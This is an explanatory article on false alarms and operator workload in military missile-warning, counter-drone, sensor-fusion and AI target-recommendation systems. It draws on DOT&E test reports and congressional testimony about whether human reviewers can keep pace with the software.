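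A more dangerous fault affected a version of the Navy system on Army Apaches. Its sensors failed several times on operations, and the only indication was visual, according to DOT&E's *Army Integration of the Department of the Navy (DON) Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasure*. A crew looking outside could miss the indication and assume that no missile warning meant nobody had fired. The Army gave pilots a workaround procedure, but DOT&E considered the indication insufficient. An audible fault warning would help, though it would add another sound to the cockpit. The earlier CH-53E version had a serious failure every 26 hours on average, against a requirement of 130 hours.

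### What is secret and what is missing

Even less public information is available about acoustic detectors. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures* describes a test in Alabama in which special-operations helicopters carried an acoustic threat-alert system along with other sensors. The testers recorded live fire and background signals. Developers need such recordings to learn what sets off false alarms. DOT&E gave no results. No named official or scholar appears to have given a public count of false base-attack alarms, and the public findings on Tower 22 don't include one.

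Even when testers collect the right data, the public rarely sees the results. An Army test of another missile-warning system, completed in 2022, measured its false-alarm rate. DOT&E's *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)* reports that the Army shortened the test, but the detailed results are in a classified report. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)* lists 32 test events in fiscal year 2024, 20 of them on protecting aircraft, but gives no false-alarm figures.

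Test locations still offer clues about what can affect a warning system's performance. The Army flew an Apache through the Los Angeles area to see how dense background signals would affect a new radar-warning receiver, according to DOT&E's *AN/APR-39E(V)2 Modernized Radar Warning Receiver (MRWR)*. Testers evidently expected civilian signals to make a difference, so an outsider can reasonably infer that a false-alarm rate measured over an empty desert would not apply over a city.

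Even this limited record is becoming harder to use. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon called this a security measure. POGO, a government watchdog group, found that the files were still online in mid-August and published links to them. It also reports that DOT&E had earlier lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. According to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The GAO did not identify a weapon for which this had happened.

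### Detecting drones at five bases

The largest public test of counter-drone systems took place at five sites in the Central Command region between November 2019 and March 2020. DOT&E reports that teams playing the enemy flew 281 sorties against 11 systems, mostly with commercial drones weighing under 20 pounds. The systems were already in use at the sites, so the test included the local rules, equipment and staff.

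Most systems detected drones adequately, but stopping them remained difficult. Combinations of systems performed best. Operators of several systems said they had little training or experience, which a better alert wouldn't have fixed. Nor would it have shortened the rules for engaging drones, which were lengthy at some sites and may have delayed the response.

DOT&E published no detection percentages, false-alarm rates or workload ratings, but the number of sorties limits what the test could have shown. If testers divided the sorties evenly, each system faced about 26. A system that detected all 26 drones could still have a true detection rate as low as 89%, at 95% confidence. In each of two follow-up tests in the United States, testers flew about 60 sorties against a single system, enough for a perfect score to establish a detection rate of at least about 95%. Neither calculation estimates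 how many false alarms an operator would get in a month with no attacks.

*Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2025) explains that radars can mistake clutter for drones and that acoustic sensors are vulnerable to noise. It also argues that prototype tests create false confidence, partly because the target drones don't realistically imitate enemy ones. The 2019–20 test used teams trained to fly realistic attacks, but it included no swarms.

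After that test, DOT&E recommended standard measures so that buyers could compare systems. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025) presents a European method that its developers checked in three trials. The Pentagon adopted its own standard in March 2026 but released only a summary of it, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

The Army used the new criteria in May at an event called Warden. Seventeen companies tested lasers, jammers and other equipment against more than a dozen types of drone, including a swarm. Feeney (2026), in *Army-industry collaboration advances counter-UAS technology*, reports that the Army then compared the companies' data with the drones' true flight paths. Analysts can use that comparison to count misses (drones with no matching track) and false alarms (tracks with no matching drone). Feeney, who works for the Army centre that ran the event, describes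 improvements in detection range and software but gives no figures for misses or false alarms.

### Combining sensors into fewer alerts

If a radar, a radio receiver and a camera all detect the same drone, an operator may have to handle three alerts. Fusion software matches the reports and can show a single alert. In Shephard's *Creating a decision advantage*, Brian Shand of the defence company L3Harris argued that suppliers must reduce operators' workload by turning fragmented sensor data into decisions. Defense Daily's *Counter UAS Office Wants AI/ML Capabilities To Help Operators* reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone office has also said it wants AI to reduce that workload. Both statements describe aims, and neither comes with a published measurement of how much work operators were spared.

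A lower number of alerts would not be enough evidence, because some of the reduction could come from missed drones. Suppose a radar detects 90% of drones, a radio receiver detects 80%, and their misses are independent. If the software merges duplicate reports and gives an alert when either sensor detects something, it catches 98% of drones. If it merges duplicates but waits for both sensors, it catches only 72%, though it also gives far fewer false alarms, because birds don't transmit control signals.

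An enemy could exploit the stricter rule by flying drones that receive their commands through optical fibre instead of by radio. Software that waited for the radio receiver to confirm the radar might never report such a drone. One of the drones at Warden carried a spool of optical fibre. A fair test would replay the same sensor data with and without fusion, then compare misses, false alarms and the time operators spent checking.

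The Army collected part of that evidence in Germany in April 2026, when it tested counter-drone equipment with soldiers. The Department of War says a technical team recorded the systems' performance and combined the data with the operators' feedback. The department has not published workload figures.

### Target recognition for infantry squads

Soldiers who search for targets with a small drone now have to watch its video for long periods. The Army and DARPA are developing aided target recognition (AiTR) software that lets the drone search an area by itself, mark possible targets and send them to the squad's existing handheld devices. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) reports that soldiers tried it at an exercise in Fort Irwin, California. According to the programme's lead, Mathew Wilson, the drone launched, searched and reported targets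 without further human help.

Wilson says the aims include less fatigue and faster, more accurate decisions. The published account doesn't show that the software achieved them, because it gives no detection rate, no count of false detections and no comparison with soldiers watching ordinary video. One squad leader, Sergeant Brian Ward, called the software "a game changer" and said that the more targets it could detect, the better. His opinion is evidence that soldiers want the tool, but people have liked displays that didn't help them, such as the instant replay of aircraft movements. In the headset experiments, marking figures didn't make soldiers more accurate.

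The software would save work if nobody had to fly the drone. How much attention it saves depends on how many detections are false and how long each detection takes to check. At 20 seconds each, checking 180 detections an hour would take as long as watching the video. Wilson also hopes to free soldiers to fight, but a squad that uses any saved time this way will have fewer people to notice what the software misses. As of August 2025, the Army had not fielded the system.

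### Software that recommends targets

An overloaded operator of targeting software may approve too many recommendations instead of ignoring them. Witnesses raised this concern on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She said AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person making the final decision often lacks the information or time to challenge the software.

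The witnesses' accounts don't include measurements. Shorter decision times don't by themselves prove that people check less, because software may also gather the evidence faster. Whether reviewers have time to check properly depends on how fast recommendations arrive and how long a proper check takes. If software recommends 30 targets an hour and each check takes six minutes, one hour of recommendations requires three hours of checking. A single reviewer must let a queue build up, get two colleagues to help, or cut each check to two minutes.

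Without revealing its targets, the Pentagon could insert known errors into training exercises and count how many of them reviewers catch at different speeds. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the hearing that policymakers should ask whether anyone can audit a system's decisions afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that faster targeting can make it hard to establish whether a person exercised real judgement before a strike. The Pentagon could also record when each recommendation appeared, what evidence the reviewer opened and when they approved it. These records would expose approvals made in less time than it takes to read the evidence, though they couldn't prove that a reviewer had thought carefully.
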